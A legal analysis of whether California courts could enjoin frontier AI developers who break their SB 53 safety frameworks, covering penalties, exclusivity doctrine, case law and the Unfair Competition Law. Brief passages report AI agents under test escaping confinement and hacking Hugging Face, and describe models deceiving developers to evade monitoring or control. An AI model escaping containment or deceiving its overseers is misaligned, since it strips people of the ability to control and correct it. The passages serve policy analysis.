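# Court injunctions against frontier AI training and release under California law

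## What does SB 53 require, and what would it mean to enjoin a developer?

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, is a California law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. It requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside experts will check whether each new model could help with biological weapons before release, and the developer releases one without the check. The Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million. But the state may care less about the money than about making the company stop offering the model. That takes an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and SB 53 does not provide for one when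 a developer violates its framework. Whether a California court could issue one anyway depends on older, broader laws and on how far a judge would apply them to an AI company.

### Which developers and models the act covers

Coverage depends on computing power and revenue. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model that learns from broad data and can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations, or elementary calculations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training such a model, and the computing power it intends to use also counts. So a developer one week into a run that it plans to take past 10^26 operations already falls under the act.

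A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers need a framework. A start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money would have to publish a short report on the model, but it would not need a framework until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the act applies to only a handful of companies.

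The computing threshold quickly became outdated. Soon after the signing, Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts put only a few models above it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to follow. It also warned that more efficient methods might produce more capable and riskier models below the threshold. That warning has proved correct. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run, which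 SB 53 also counts.

Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer, since one model above the computing threshold is enough and Kaplan's claim concerns most, but not all, of the year's models. But the act requires a framework that applies to the developer's frontier models, and the model in dispute might not be one. The Attorney General could point to the penalty clause, which covers a large frontier developer's failure to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", and argue that a company that chose to extend its framework to smaller models must follow it for those models too. The company would answer that the act defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models, so a promise about a smaller model falls outside the statute. A clause directing courts to construe the act liberally helps the Attorney General a little, but the company seems to have the stronger argument on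 the definitions. The company also holds the records of how much computing a model took.

The definitions may change. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update them. In November 2026, the state announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

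### What a large developer must do

SB 53's central duty, in section 22757.12(a) of the Business and Professions Code, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Several companies had published such documents voluntarily before 2025, but the words "comply with" make following the framework a legal obligation.

The framework must address catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack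 or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The developer must also describe how it reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a model or to use one extensively inside the company. The act sets the topics, but the developer chooses what to promise under each. The Attorney General can check whether a company ran a named test it promised before every release, but has almost nothing to check if the company promised only to "consider appropriate testing." *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead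 writer, lists the frameworks' level of detail among the choices California still has to make in carrying out the law.

A developer can also change the promises in its framework without anyone's permission, though if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In the example of the skipped test, the company could delete the promise of outside testing next month. The earlier release would still be a violation because the promise was in effect at the time, but it is much less clear what a court order to "comply with the framework" would then require.

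SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers are also prohibited from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. In the example, skipping the test would break the company's framework. Falsely announcing that testing was complete would be another violation, and it may be easier to prove because the Attorney General would have the statement itself.

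A frontier developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" must also report it within 15 days to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

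The bar for a critical safety incident is high. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts once the risk has materialized. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show materially increased catastrophic risk. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their confinement and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported the state's position that the episode did not meet the reporting threshold. That November, the Attorney General sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents and announced the suit in the California Department of Justice's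 *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

A developer can breach its framework in an incident that nobody has to report, so the state may have to learn of the breach some other way. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the act includes no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The act bars developers from retaliating against employees who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public, but only if those employees are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

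### What a violation costs

Under section 22757.15, a large frontier developer is liable for a civil penalty if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The penalty is "in an amount dependent upon the severity of the violation", up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to recover it. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, which reproduces the section, does not mention an injunction.

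The modest sanction fits the bill's design. An analysis for the California Assembly described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" built on transparency and far narrower than SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed.

The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which is modest for a large frontier developer. These developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so the penalty is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A developer just above that threshold takes in $1 million in about seventeen and a half hours, and one with annual revenue of $10 billion does so in less than an hour.

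The penalty cap applies to each violation, but the act does not specify how to count violations. The Attorney General might argue that each day the untested model stays on sale is a new violation, and the company would reply that it made one release and broke one promise. On a daily count, a hundred days would expose the company to as much as $100 million. On the company's count, the exposure stays at $1 million however long the model remains available, and launching a few weeks ahead of a competitor could easily be worth more than that.

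### How an injunction differs from a penalty

A civil penalty is a fine for a past violation. In the example, the Attorney General proves that the company released the model without the promised test, the court sets a sum to match the seriousness of the lapse, and the company pays. The model can stay on sale throughout. To *enjoin* the company is to control what it does next. A judge orders it to stop offering the model, perhaps until outside experts have tested it, and the company cannot pay to continue.

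A court can enforce the order through contempt, the offense of disobeying a judge. California's Code of Civil Procedure caps the ordinary punishment at a $1,000 fine and five days in jail for each contempt. But if a person refuses to do something the court ordered that is still within their power, the court can jail them until they do it. It can sanction the company as well as executives who knew of the order and ignored it. The threat of jail for a chief executive can therefore deter a company that would accept a $1 million penalty as a cost of launching on time.

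A mistaken injunction is also much harder to undo than a mistaken penalty. A company that pays a penalty and wins on appeal can get its money back, but if it wins after six months under an order not to release a model, it has still lost those months to its competitors, and its customers have gone without the model.

A request for an injunction would go to a superior court, the general trial court in each of California's 58 counties. Injunctions belong to equity, the body of law that English judges developed for disputes that money alone could not put right. Equity cases have no jury, so a single judge, probably with no technical training, would decide the facts and whether a frontier model stays available. The judge would have considerable discretion over whether to grant an injunction and how to word it.

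The judge could act at different stages of the case:

- A **temporary restraining order** is a very short emergency order. It holds things in place until the judge can hear a request for something longer.
- A **preliminary injunction** comes before trial and lasts until the court decides the case. The judge grants or refuses it on a forecast of who will win, before either side has presented its full evidence.
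- A **permanent injunction** forms part of the final judgment, after the state has proved its case. Despite the name, a court can later change or end it if circumstances change.

Developers often replace their models within months, and a complex civil case can take years to reach trial. An order issued only at final judgment might concern a model nobody still uses, so pretrial orders matter most to a state that wants to stop a particular release.

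Lawyers also distinguish between *prohibitory* injunctions, which forbid an act, such as releasing the untested model, and *mandatory* injunctions, which require one, such as carrying out the test. The distinction is less clear once the model is already on sale. An order to stop offering the model is worded as a prohibition, but the company would have to shut down a running service and cut off its customers, and California courts consider an order's effect as well as its wording. The classification matters because an appeal normally suspends a mandatory injunction automatically but leaves a prohibitory one in force.

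SB 53 provides for injunctions only in the whistleblower provisions it added to the Labor Code. An employee punished by a developer for reporting a danger can ask a superior court for temporary or preliminary relief, and only has to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The court can then issue a preliminary or permanent injunction if it is "just and proper", and an appeal does not suspend any of these orders. Section 22757.15 contains no equivalent provision for the Attorney General to use when a developer violates its framework.

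## Do SB 53's civil penalties rule out an injunction?

Suppose the Attorney General sues the company that skipped its promised outside test and asks the judge to keep the model off the market until experts have run the test. The company will probably begin by arguing that the judge has no such power, because the Legislature set a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking a framework and a court cannot add a sanction that the Legislature left out. This is an exclusivity argument, which treats the remedy in a statute as the only remedy.

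The argument is largely right if SB 53 is read alone. Section 22757.15 authorizes only a penalty, so an Attorney General who relied on it for an injunction would have a weak case. But other laws may allow an injunction, mainly the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which lets California courts enjoin business practices that break some other law. To win, the company has to show that the Legislature also took away those older remedies when it created the penalty. It probably cannot, although several features of SB 53 and its history help its case.

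### What the Legislature left out

The company's best evidence is SB 1047, an earlier bill by Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a year before SB 53. The bill's text is in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. Section 22606(a) would have let the Attorney General seek civil penalties, damages, "injunctive or declaratory relief" and any other relief the court considered appropriate. The bill would also have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. SB 53 contains neither a rule against dangerous releases nor an express power to enjoin them.

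SB 1047 would also have required developers to build the capability for a "full shutdown", which covered a model's training as well as its operation, before they started training. A company might cite the loss of this provision too, but it is weaker evidence. Developers would have set the conditions for a shutdown in their own safety protocols, and the enforcement section did not mention shutdowns. Dropping the requirement changed what companies have to build, but it does not seem to limit what judges can order.

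The missing injunction clause is more serious evidence, but it is not conclusive. In 2024, SB 1047 authorized injunctions under the bill itself and also included a savings clause, a provision that preserves existing remedies under other laws. In 2025, the drafters of SB 53 removed the injunction provision but kept the savings clause almost word for word. If they had wanted to rule out injunctions altogether, they would have had reason to remove both.

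The company would next point to the whistleblower provisions, the only part of SB 53 that provides for injunctions. When a legislature includes a remedy in one part of an act and omits it from another, courts often infer that the omission was deliberate. The inference is weaker than usual here because the whistleblower clause also lowers the standard of proof to reasonable cause, requires the judge to consider the chilling effect on other employees, and removes the stay on appeal. The legislature would have had reason to write those rules even if it assumed that courts could already enjoin a framework violation under other law. The wording also seems to come from older whistleblower law. SB 1047 offered employees "appropriate temporary or preliminary injunctive relief" by reference to two existing sections of the Labor Code, and SB 53 uses the same phrase.

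The Legislature could easily have authorized injunctions in SB 53, as it has in other California statutes. For example, *Civil Code section 1749.8.4*, as reproduced by Public.Law, sets a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, which only the Attorney General can recover. A second subdivision entitles an Attorney General who wins to "preventive relief, including a permanent or temporary injunction". SB 53 also has a civil penalty that only the Attorney General can recover, but it has no matching provision for injunctions.

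The comparison also helps the Attorney General, though. In section 1749.8.4, "only" plainly limits who can collect the penalty, because the next subdivision provides for injunctions. Under SB 53, a civil penalty "described in this section" is likewise recoverable in an action "brought only by the Attorney General", which stops a district attorney or a customer from suing for the $1 million. Reading those words to bar the Attorney General from seeking anything else is strained. Section 1749.8.4 also entitles the Attorney General to relief after winning, whereas a judge can refuse an injunction under the UCL. An express clause therefore adds something even where the UCL already applies, so its absence from SB 53 may mean only that the Attorney General has to persuade the judge to grant an injunction.

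### What legislators discussed

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a September 11, 2025 hearing, gives the company some support. It lists injunctive relief among the powers that SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General. It then calls SB 53's version "a much more lenient enforcement mechanism and penalty" and, in a comparison with a New York bill, describes liability under SB 53 as capped at $1 million. Members who read the analysis knew that the earlier bill had an injunction clause and that the new one was more lenient.

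The analysis does not discuss whether a court could enjoin a framework violation under SB 53 or the UCL. Its list of how amendments had narrowed SB 53 includes the loss of independent audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but not the removal of any injunction clause. Those who wrote to the committee also treated the sanction as monetary. Anthropic, supporting the bill, wrote that companies would have to answer for their commitments "or face monetary penalties". The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that $1 million was excessive for a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to fix violations before any enforcement.

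A company could fairly say that both sides bargained over fines. But nobody in these passages proposed barring UCL claims, and trade groups that feared those claims could have asked for a clause making the penalty the exclusive remedy. The phrase about capped liability is also imprecise, since the cap applies to each violation and not to the company's total liability. A judge would be unlikely to infer a ban on injunctions from a staff summary that never mentions one.

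### The rule that a new duty carries only its own remedy

The company can also invoke a general rule of interpretation, which the California Supreme Court stated in *Rojo v. Kliger* (1990). If a statute creates a right that did not exist at common law (judge-made law) and provides a "comprehensive and detailed remedial scheme" for it, a plaintiff can use only the statute's remedy. If the right already existed, the statutory remedy is normally an additional one, and the plaintiff can choose between the old remedy and the new.

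SB 53's central duty appears to be new. Before the act, a company that published a safety policy and then ignored it might have deceived people, but it had no general duty to follow the policy. A company arguing that the civil penalties rule out an injunction would still have difficulty showing that the act's remedial scheme is "comprehensive and detailed". The scheme, in section 22757.15, is two sentences long and includes no agency investigation, no hearing, and no step that the state must take before going to court.

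In *Rojo*, two medical assistants sued the doctor they worked for, alleging sexual harassment. He argued that California's employment discrimination act provided their only remedy. That act had a far more elaborate scheme than SB 53. One state body investigated complaints and tried to settle them, another heard the cases that did not settle, and an employee could sue under the act only after receiving a letter giving permission. The court still allowed the women to bring claims outside the act, because the Legislature had disclaimed any intent to repeal other state laws on discrimination. The court considered that language clear enough that it did not need the exclusive-remedy rule. It added that the Legislature knows how to make a remedy exclusive when it wants to, as it did for workers' compensation.

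So the company's best authority for the rule is a case in which the side invoking the rule lost. But the Attorney General can use only part of the court's reasoning. The court also relied on the several claims that the common law already gave harassed employees, and there is no comparable older claim against a developer that breaks its framework. The Attorney General would therefore have to rely more on SB 53's savings clause.

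An older case went further and allowed an injunction under a statute that did not provide for one. In January 1946, Morris Orloff bought a ticket to a racetrack and went in, but the staff ejected him. They ejected him again in February. Orloff said they had no cause. California's Civil Code made it unlawful for a racetrack to turn away a sober, well-behaved adult with a ticket, and entitled the excluded person to actual damages plus $100. Orloff asked instead for an order to let him in, and the trial court dismissed the case when he refused to change his claim to one for damages.

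The California Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *Orloff v. Los Angeles Turf Club* (1947). The court reasoned that the exclusive-remedy rule came from the principle that courts should read a statute narrowly when it changes the common law, which the Civil Code had replaced with a requirement to read its provisions liberally. It also noted that the statute set up no special procedure and did not expressly exclude an injunction. The court found the statutory remedy plainly inadequate because the harm of being thrown out was hard to value in money and $100 was a "relatively insignificant" sum for the violation of a clear right.

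Much of this applies to SB 53 too. The judges limited their point about narrow reading to the original codes, which don't include the Business and Professions Code, but SB 53 has its own clause requiring liberal construction. Its penalty is tiny compared with a large developer's revenue, so it is open to the same complaint as the $100 in Orloff. The penalty also doesn't compensate anyone an untested model might injure.

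Orloff is an imperfect match for SB 53, because the California Supreme Court distinguished the statute in that case from those that provide a "special procedure for enforcing a penalty". The remedy in Orloff was mostly compensation paid to the plaintiff, whereas SB 53 provides only a penalty, which only the Attorney General can sue to recover. The company would argue that this is a special procedure. The Attorney General would answer that it is an ordinary civil suit with a named plaintiff, which seems the better description but would not necessarily prevail.

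A later dispute with the same racetrack operator, *Flores v. Los Angeles Turf*, involved a more exclusive scheme. By the time the California Supreme Court decided the case in 1961, the law gave an ejected patron an administrative hearing, and a court in the case concluded that this hearing was his exclusive remedy against future exclusion. The court in *Rojo* cited *Flores* as authority for the exclusive-remedy rule. SB 53 provides no similar hearing for a developer or the state.

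### Orders that enforce a penalty

Civil Code section 3369 raises a different difficulty. The California Supreme Court quoted the section as it then stood in *Stop Youth Addiction, Inc. v. Lucky Stores, Inc.* (1998), a case about cigarette sales. It barred preventive relief, such as an injunction, "to enforce a penalty or forfeiture in any case". It also barred such relief to enforce a penal law, except in a case of nuisance or where another law allowed it. The concern is that, without such rules, the state could avoid the ordinary process for punishing people by getting a judge to forbid the conduct in advance and then jailing anyone who disobeyed.

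The section gives the company a strong objection to a suit brought under SB 53 alone. A penalty is the only consequence the act attaches to a framework violation, so an order forbidding the violation looks like an indirect way to enforce the penalty. The Attorney General could reply that the order would enforce the duty in section 22757.12, which is separate from the penalty provision, but would prefer not to rely on that argument.

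The UCL makes it unnecessary, because its section 17202 allows specific or preventive relief "to enforce a penalty, forfeiture, or penal law in a case of unfair competition", "notwithstanding" section 3369. The judges traced the two provisions' common history in the same opinion. Section 3369 originally had an exception only for nuisance. In 1933 the Legislature extended the exception to unfair competition, and the modern UCL grew from that amendment. The Legislature added "unlawful" practices to those a court could enjoin in 1963, and moved the whole law to the Business and Professions Code in 1977. The general ban on enforcing penalties by injunction and the UCL's exemption from it are therefore parts of one design. For an Attorney General trying to prove a framework violation, section 3369 is mainly a reason to sue under the UCL rather than under SB 53 alone.

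### Whether SB 53 displaces the UCL

If the Attorney General sues under the UCL, section 17205 of that law weighs against the exclusivity argument. It makes UCL remedies cumulative, meaning that they add to the remedies and penalties under all other California laws, "unless otherwise expressly provided". The Legislature can make an exception for a particular statute, but the default favors the Attorney General.

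Stop Youth Addiction, a for-profit corporation, accused the retailer Lucky Stores of selling cigarettes to minors. A Penal Code section made such sales a crime and let local government lawyers bring civil actions over them. It gave private parties no right to sue and did not mention the UCL. Lucky argued that this section and a later act on tobacco enforcement formed a comprehensive scheme that ruled out a UCL suit. The California Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to one.

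The judges understood Lucky to be claiming that the tobacco laws had repealed part of the UCL by implication. California courts presume strongly against implied repeal and require the two laws to be so inconsistent that they cannot operate together. The judges found that the tobacco laws and the UCL could. Section 17205 also requires exceptions to be made "expressly", which the judges held means in direct or unmistakable terms. Accepting an implied exception would have meant reading that word out of the statute. The judges also gave examples of laws in which the Legislature had expressly limited the UCL. Civil Code section 7104, for instance, describes its remedies as "the exclusive remedies available to any person" and also names government agencies and law enforcement officials.

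SB 53 has no such sentence, and the two laws can easily operate together. In the example, a judge could order the company to pay $400,000 for releasing the model without the test and to withhold the model until the test is complete, and the company could obey both orders. The company would argue that the laws still conflict, because a Legislature that capped the penalty at $1 million cannot have meant to expose a company to an order costing it many times that sum. The judges left a little room for this argument, since they declined to decide whether the Legislature could ever displace part of the UCL by implication. But a difference in severity is not the kind of contradiction they required. Lucky faced a demand for $10 billion under the UCL alongside the Penal Code's own sanctions, and the size of the demand did not defeat the suit at that stage.

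An Attorney General would also start from a better position than the plaintiff in 1998. Lucky conceded that public prosecutors could bring UCL claims over cigarette sales, and disputed only whether a private party could. Justice Janice Rogers Brown, the lone dissenter, objected that the plaintiff was a corporation whose sole shareholder was its lawyer's mother, and that it had sued 431 retailers. The Attorney General at the time also opposed the suit, warning of "vigilante justice". These objections would not apply to a suit brought by the state. Voters amended the UCL in 2004 through Proposition 64, but the California Supreme Court has continued to rely on its reasoning about cumulative remedies.

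In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers sue under the UCL, using breaches of a federal law on savings accounts to show that the bank's practices were unlawful. The federal law had originally allowed customers to sue banks for damages over poor disclosure, but Congress repealed that right with effect from 2001. The bank argued that the customers were reviving a remedy that Congress had abolished. Its exclusivity argument was stronger than a developer's would be under SB 53, because Congress had enacted the remedy and then removed it, whereas the California Legislature never enacted SB 1047's injunction clause.

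The bank lost. The judges explained that a UCL suit enforces the UCL itself, which has its own limited remedies, and uses the other law only to define what is unlawful. To block the suit, "another provision must actually 'bar' the action or clearly permit the conduct." Congress had left in place a savings clause for consistent state laws, and the judges treated that as permission for the suit. The bank also cited a failed 2001 bill that would have restored the right to sue, but the judges gave it no weight because it didn't show what Congress intended for state-law claims. The same can be said of SB 1047, since leaving an injunction out of SB 53 is a different decision from barring one under the UCL.

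Defense lawyers read the case more narrowly. The law firm Seyfarth told clients in a legal update that the court had accepted the defendants' general rule, under which a UCL claim fails if the legislature specifically meant to preclude private enforcement, and that the customers won only through an exception. The court did agree that a plaintiff cannot use the UCL to "plead around" a legislative decision to foreclose private suits. On that reading, the words "only by the Attorney General" could be an obstacle for a customer or an advocacy group that based a UCL suit on a framework violation. They would not help a developer against the Attorney General, whom the Legislature chose as the enforcer.

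The words "clearly permit the conduct" matter more, because SB 53 permits some conduct. A developer can meet the reporting duty by including its release report in a larger document, such as a system card. A misleading statement about risk does not violate the act if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. A UCL claim that treats either as a violation of SB 53 should fail. The act has no comparable protection for a developer that breaks its own framework. The trade groups requested a 60-day period for fixing violations, but the enacted law does not include one.

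### How far the savings clause goes

Section 5(c) of SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), provides that the act's duties and obligations are cumulative with those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". "Law" ought to include the common law as well as statutes, since the California Supreme Court read the savings clause in *Rojo* that way. If so, section 5(c) would also protect a public nuisance claim.

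The clause preserves remedies under *existing* law, and a careful company would argue that there was no remedy for breaking a safety framework before SB 53 because doing so was not unlawful. On this view, the Attorney General is asking for a new remedy for a new wrong, and the clause has nothing to preserve. The company could add that the whistleblower section expressly makes its remedies cumulative, in nearly the same words as UCL section 17205, while the penalty section has no such provision.

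The first point proves too much, because the remedy that existed before SB 53 was an injunction against *any* unlawful business practice, and that remedy has always reached conduct that the Legislature prohibits later. Bank of America made a similar argument in *Rose*, claiming that the UCL was too general to count as one of the state laws that Congress had preserved. The court answered that it did not matter whether the state borrowed the federal rules through a specific enactment or through a general law such as the UCL. The penalty section also does not need a provision like the one in the whistleblower section, because section 17205 already makes UCL remedies cumulative across every California statute.

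The rest of section 5, which lists what SB 53 overrides and what overrides it, also favors the Attorney General. SB 53 gives way to federal law that preempts it and to conflicting terms in a developer's contract with the federal government. It overrides local rules about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk that a city or county adopted on or after January 1, 2025. The UCL is not listed among the laws that SB 53 overrides. The company also could not argue that the Legislature, by displacing local rules, meant to displace state law as well. The doctor in *Rojo* and the retailer in *Stop Youth Addiction* both made versions of that argument and lost.

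### Which reading is stronger

The Attorney General has the stronger argument. The company relies entirely on inferences from a bill that the Governor vetoed, a clause written for employees, and what a committee did not discuss. Section 17205 requires an express exception, but SB 53 contains no exception to the UCL, and its savings clause supports the Attorney General's reading. The company's inferences are reasonable evidence that the Legislature did not create an injunction remedy in SB 53, but poor evidence that it abolished one available under another law.

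None of the four main precedents concerned SB 53, and the most recent, *Rose*, predates it by twelve years. The suits filed in San Francisco in November 2026 would raise this question only if they seek an injunction based on a framework violation. Even then, a superior court's answer would not bind other courts unless an appellate court adopted it in a published decision.

Even if a court held that SB 53's penalties are not the only remedy, the developer could still use its evidence of the Legislature's intent to argue against a broad injunction. Trial judges had dismissed the claims of Orloff, Stop Youth Addiction and the bank's customers at the outset, and the Supreme Court mainly had to decide whether those claims could go ahead. In *Stop Youth Addiction*, Justice Marvin Baxter agreed that the suit could proceed but wrote separately to stress that an injunction is at the trial court's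 discretion and that the judge might still refuse one. A developer could tell the trial judge that the Legislature considered a power to stop dangerous models in 2024, settled in 2025 for transparency and a $1 million penalty, and can hardly have expected a court to order a widely used model withdrawn over one missed test. That argument is a weak reason to dismiss the case, but it could persuade the judge to order something narrower than a shutdown.

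## How could the Unfair Competition Law turn a broken framework into grounds for a court order?

The UCL prohibits "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". In *Cel-Tech Communications, Inc. v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Company* (1999), the California Supreme Court relied on the word "or" to hold that the law covers three separate kinds of misconduct, known as prongs. A plaintiff has to prove only one. Until 1992 the law covered only practices, which implies some repetition. The Legislature then added single acts, and the court confirmed in *Zhang v. Super. Ct* (2013) that one instance can support a claim. So a developer could not defend itself by showing that it had broken its framework only once.

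Suppose a developer's framework promises not to release any model that can guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon unless a filter that blocks such requests is running. In March, the company's own tests show that a new model can do this. In April, with a competitor about to launch, the company releases the model before the filter is ready. The Attorney General could challenge the release under all three prongs of the Unfair Competition Law, but the prongs require different proof and support different orders.

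### Borrowing a violation of SB 53

Under the unlawful prong, the plaintiff shows that a business broke another law and asks for the UCL's remedies. Lawyers call this "borrowing" the other law, and they call the breach the "predicate violation." In *Farmers Ins. Exchange v. Superior Court (People)* (1992), the California Supreme Court quoted that description of the UCL from the Attorney General's brief.

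The Attorney General had sued insurers under both the Insurance Code and the UCL for refusing to sell good drivers the discounted policies that a 1988 ballot measure required. The trial judge dismissed the Insurance Code claim because the state had not gone to the Insurance Commissioner first, but kept the UCL claim. The California Supreme Court agreed that the UCL claim could go to court, but held that it had to wait until the commissioner had considered the dispute. Courts do this when a case depends on questions that the law assigns to an expert agency. A developer could not delay a suit in the same way, because SB 53 has no agency process for the state to go through first.

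In 1942, the California Supreme Court refused to enjoin a violation of a penal ordinance on competition because the unfair competition statute of the time did not cover violations of other laws. A 1963 amendment added "unlawful" practices to the statute. Justice Joyce Kennard, writing separately in *Cel-Tech*, explained that courts could then enjoin a business practice that violated a statutory duty, even if the statute creating the duty did not authorize an injunction.

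In the example, the Attorney General would have to prove that:

- the company is a large frontier developer and the model is one its framework covers;
- the promise about the filter was in force on the day of the release;
- the model was above the threshold; and
- the filter was not running.

The state would not have to show that anyone used the model to make a weapon, that any customer believed the promise, or that the company meant to break it.

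The threshold is likely to cause the state the most trouble. If the framework covers models that "we determine" can guide a non-expert, the state has to prove what the company determined, which may differ from what the model can do. In the example, the March tests prove it. The state would have a harder case against a company that released the model before finishing its tests, unless the company's framework also promised to finish them.

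Some of the evidence should be public. According to the text of SB 53 in AGORA, a large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also describe how much outside evaluators were involved and what other steps it took to follow its framework. The company can redact trade secrets and material whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years, so the Attorney General could request it in the lawsuit.

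### Where the good-faith defense matters

Suppose the company's report on the new model falsely states that every safeguard in the framework is in place. SB 53 separately prohibits false statements about compliance, so the Attorney General has a second violation to borrow. But here the company can invoke the act's exemption for reasonable, good-faith statements. The exemption might apply if the engineers had told the report's author that the filter was running and the author had no reason to doubt them.

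If a judge accepts that account, the company has a defense against the claim about the statement but not against the claim about the release, which the exemption does not cover. An executive who sincerely believed that the filter was unnecessary would still have released the model without it. Sincerity does not undo the violation, though the judge might consider it later when deciding whether an injunction is fair.

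The Attorney General could also sue over the same statement under the fraudulent prong, which does not depend on SB 53. A public prosecutor must show that members of the public are likely to be deceived, but does not have to find anyone who actually was. The company would argue that SB 53's good-faith defense should protect it here too, since the Legislature has already decided which statements about AI risk deserve punishment.

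*Cel-Tech* suggests that this argument would probably fail. Los Angeles Cellular, one of two federally licensed cellular carriers in its area, sold phones below cost to gain subscribers, each of whom it valued at about $1,500. A separate statute prohibited below-cost sales made for the purpose of injuring competitors, and the company had no such purpose. It argued that its sales were therefore lawful and that the UCL could not prohibit them. The California Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that a statute does not permit an act merely by failing to prohibit it, just as the statute that defines robbery does not make murder lawful.

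The *Cel-Tech* court did find actual permission in another section, under which cellular providers "shall be permitted" to sell below cost in a good-faith effort to match a competitor's lawful price. SB 53 has no similar language for statements about risk. Its good-faith clause provides only that "this subdivision does not apply", which reads more like a limit on one prohibition than permission to mislead people by accident. In reply, the company could cite a 1980 decision in which an appeal court refused to let the Attorney General use the UCL against wholesalers and retailers whom a packaging law expressly exempted. The *Cel-Tech* court agreed with the principle behind that decision but took no position on whether the appeal court had applied it correctly.

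Even if the fraud claim succeeds, it is a weak basis for taking the model off the market. The company's wrong is saying that a safeguard exists when it doesn't, and it can fix that by publishing a correction. The false advertising law has the same weakness. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17535* lets courts enjoin violations of that law in almost the same words as the UCL. To have the model withdrawn, the state must prove that releasing it was wrong, regardless of what the company said about it.

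### When the release is only "unfair"

The unfair prong would matter most if the SB 53 claim failed. That claim might fail because the company trained the model with too little computing power for the act to apply, or because it deleted the promise about the filter the day before the release. The Attorney General could still argue that the release was unfair, but would have trouble establishing what "unfair" means.

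When a company sues a direct competitor, *Cel-Tech* requires conduct that threatens an early-stage antitrust violation or otherwise significantly harms competition. The judges confined that test to disputes between competitors. Fourteen years later, in *Zhang*, the California Supreme Court described the test for consumer cases as unsettled and declined to choose among the versions that lower courts were using. Three of them would take the example in different directions:

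- **A link to existing law.** Some courts require the plaintiff to tie the claim to a policy in a specific constitutional, statutory or regulatory provision. The Attorney General could cite SB 53's opening findings, which state that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The company would answer that the same sentence gives the Legislature's purpose as transparency, and that a finding is not a rule.
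- **Weighing harm against reasons.** Other courts compare the effect on the victim with the company's justifications. A judge would have to set a small chance of mass death against the ordinary usefulness of the model to its customers, probably after hearing experts who disagree about the size of the chance.
- **Substantial injury.** Another test asks whether consumers suffered a substantial injury that they could not avoid and that no benefit outweighs. In April nobody has suffered one. Most of the people a biological weapon might kill would not be the company's customers either, which fits awkwardly with a test about consumers.

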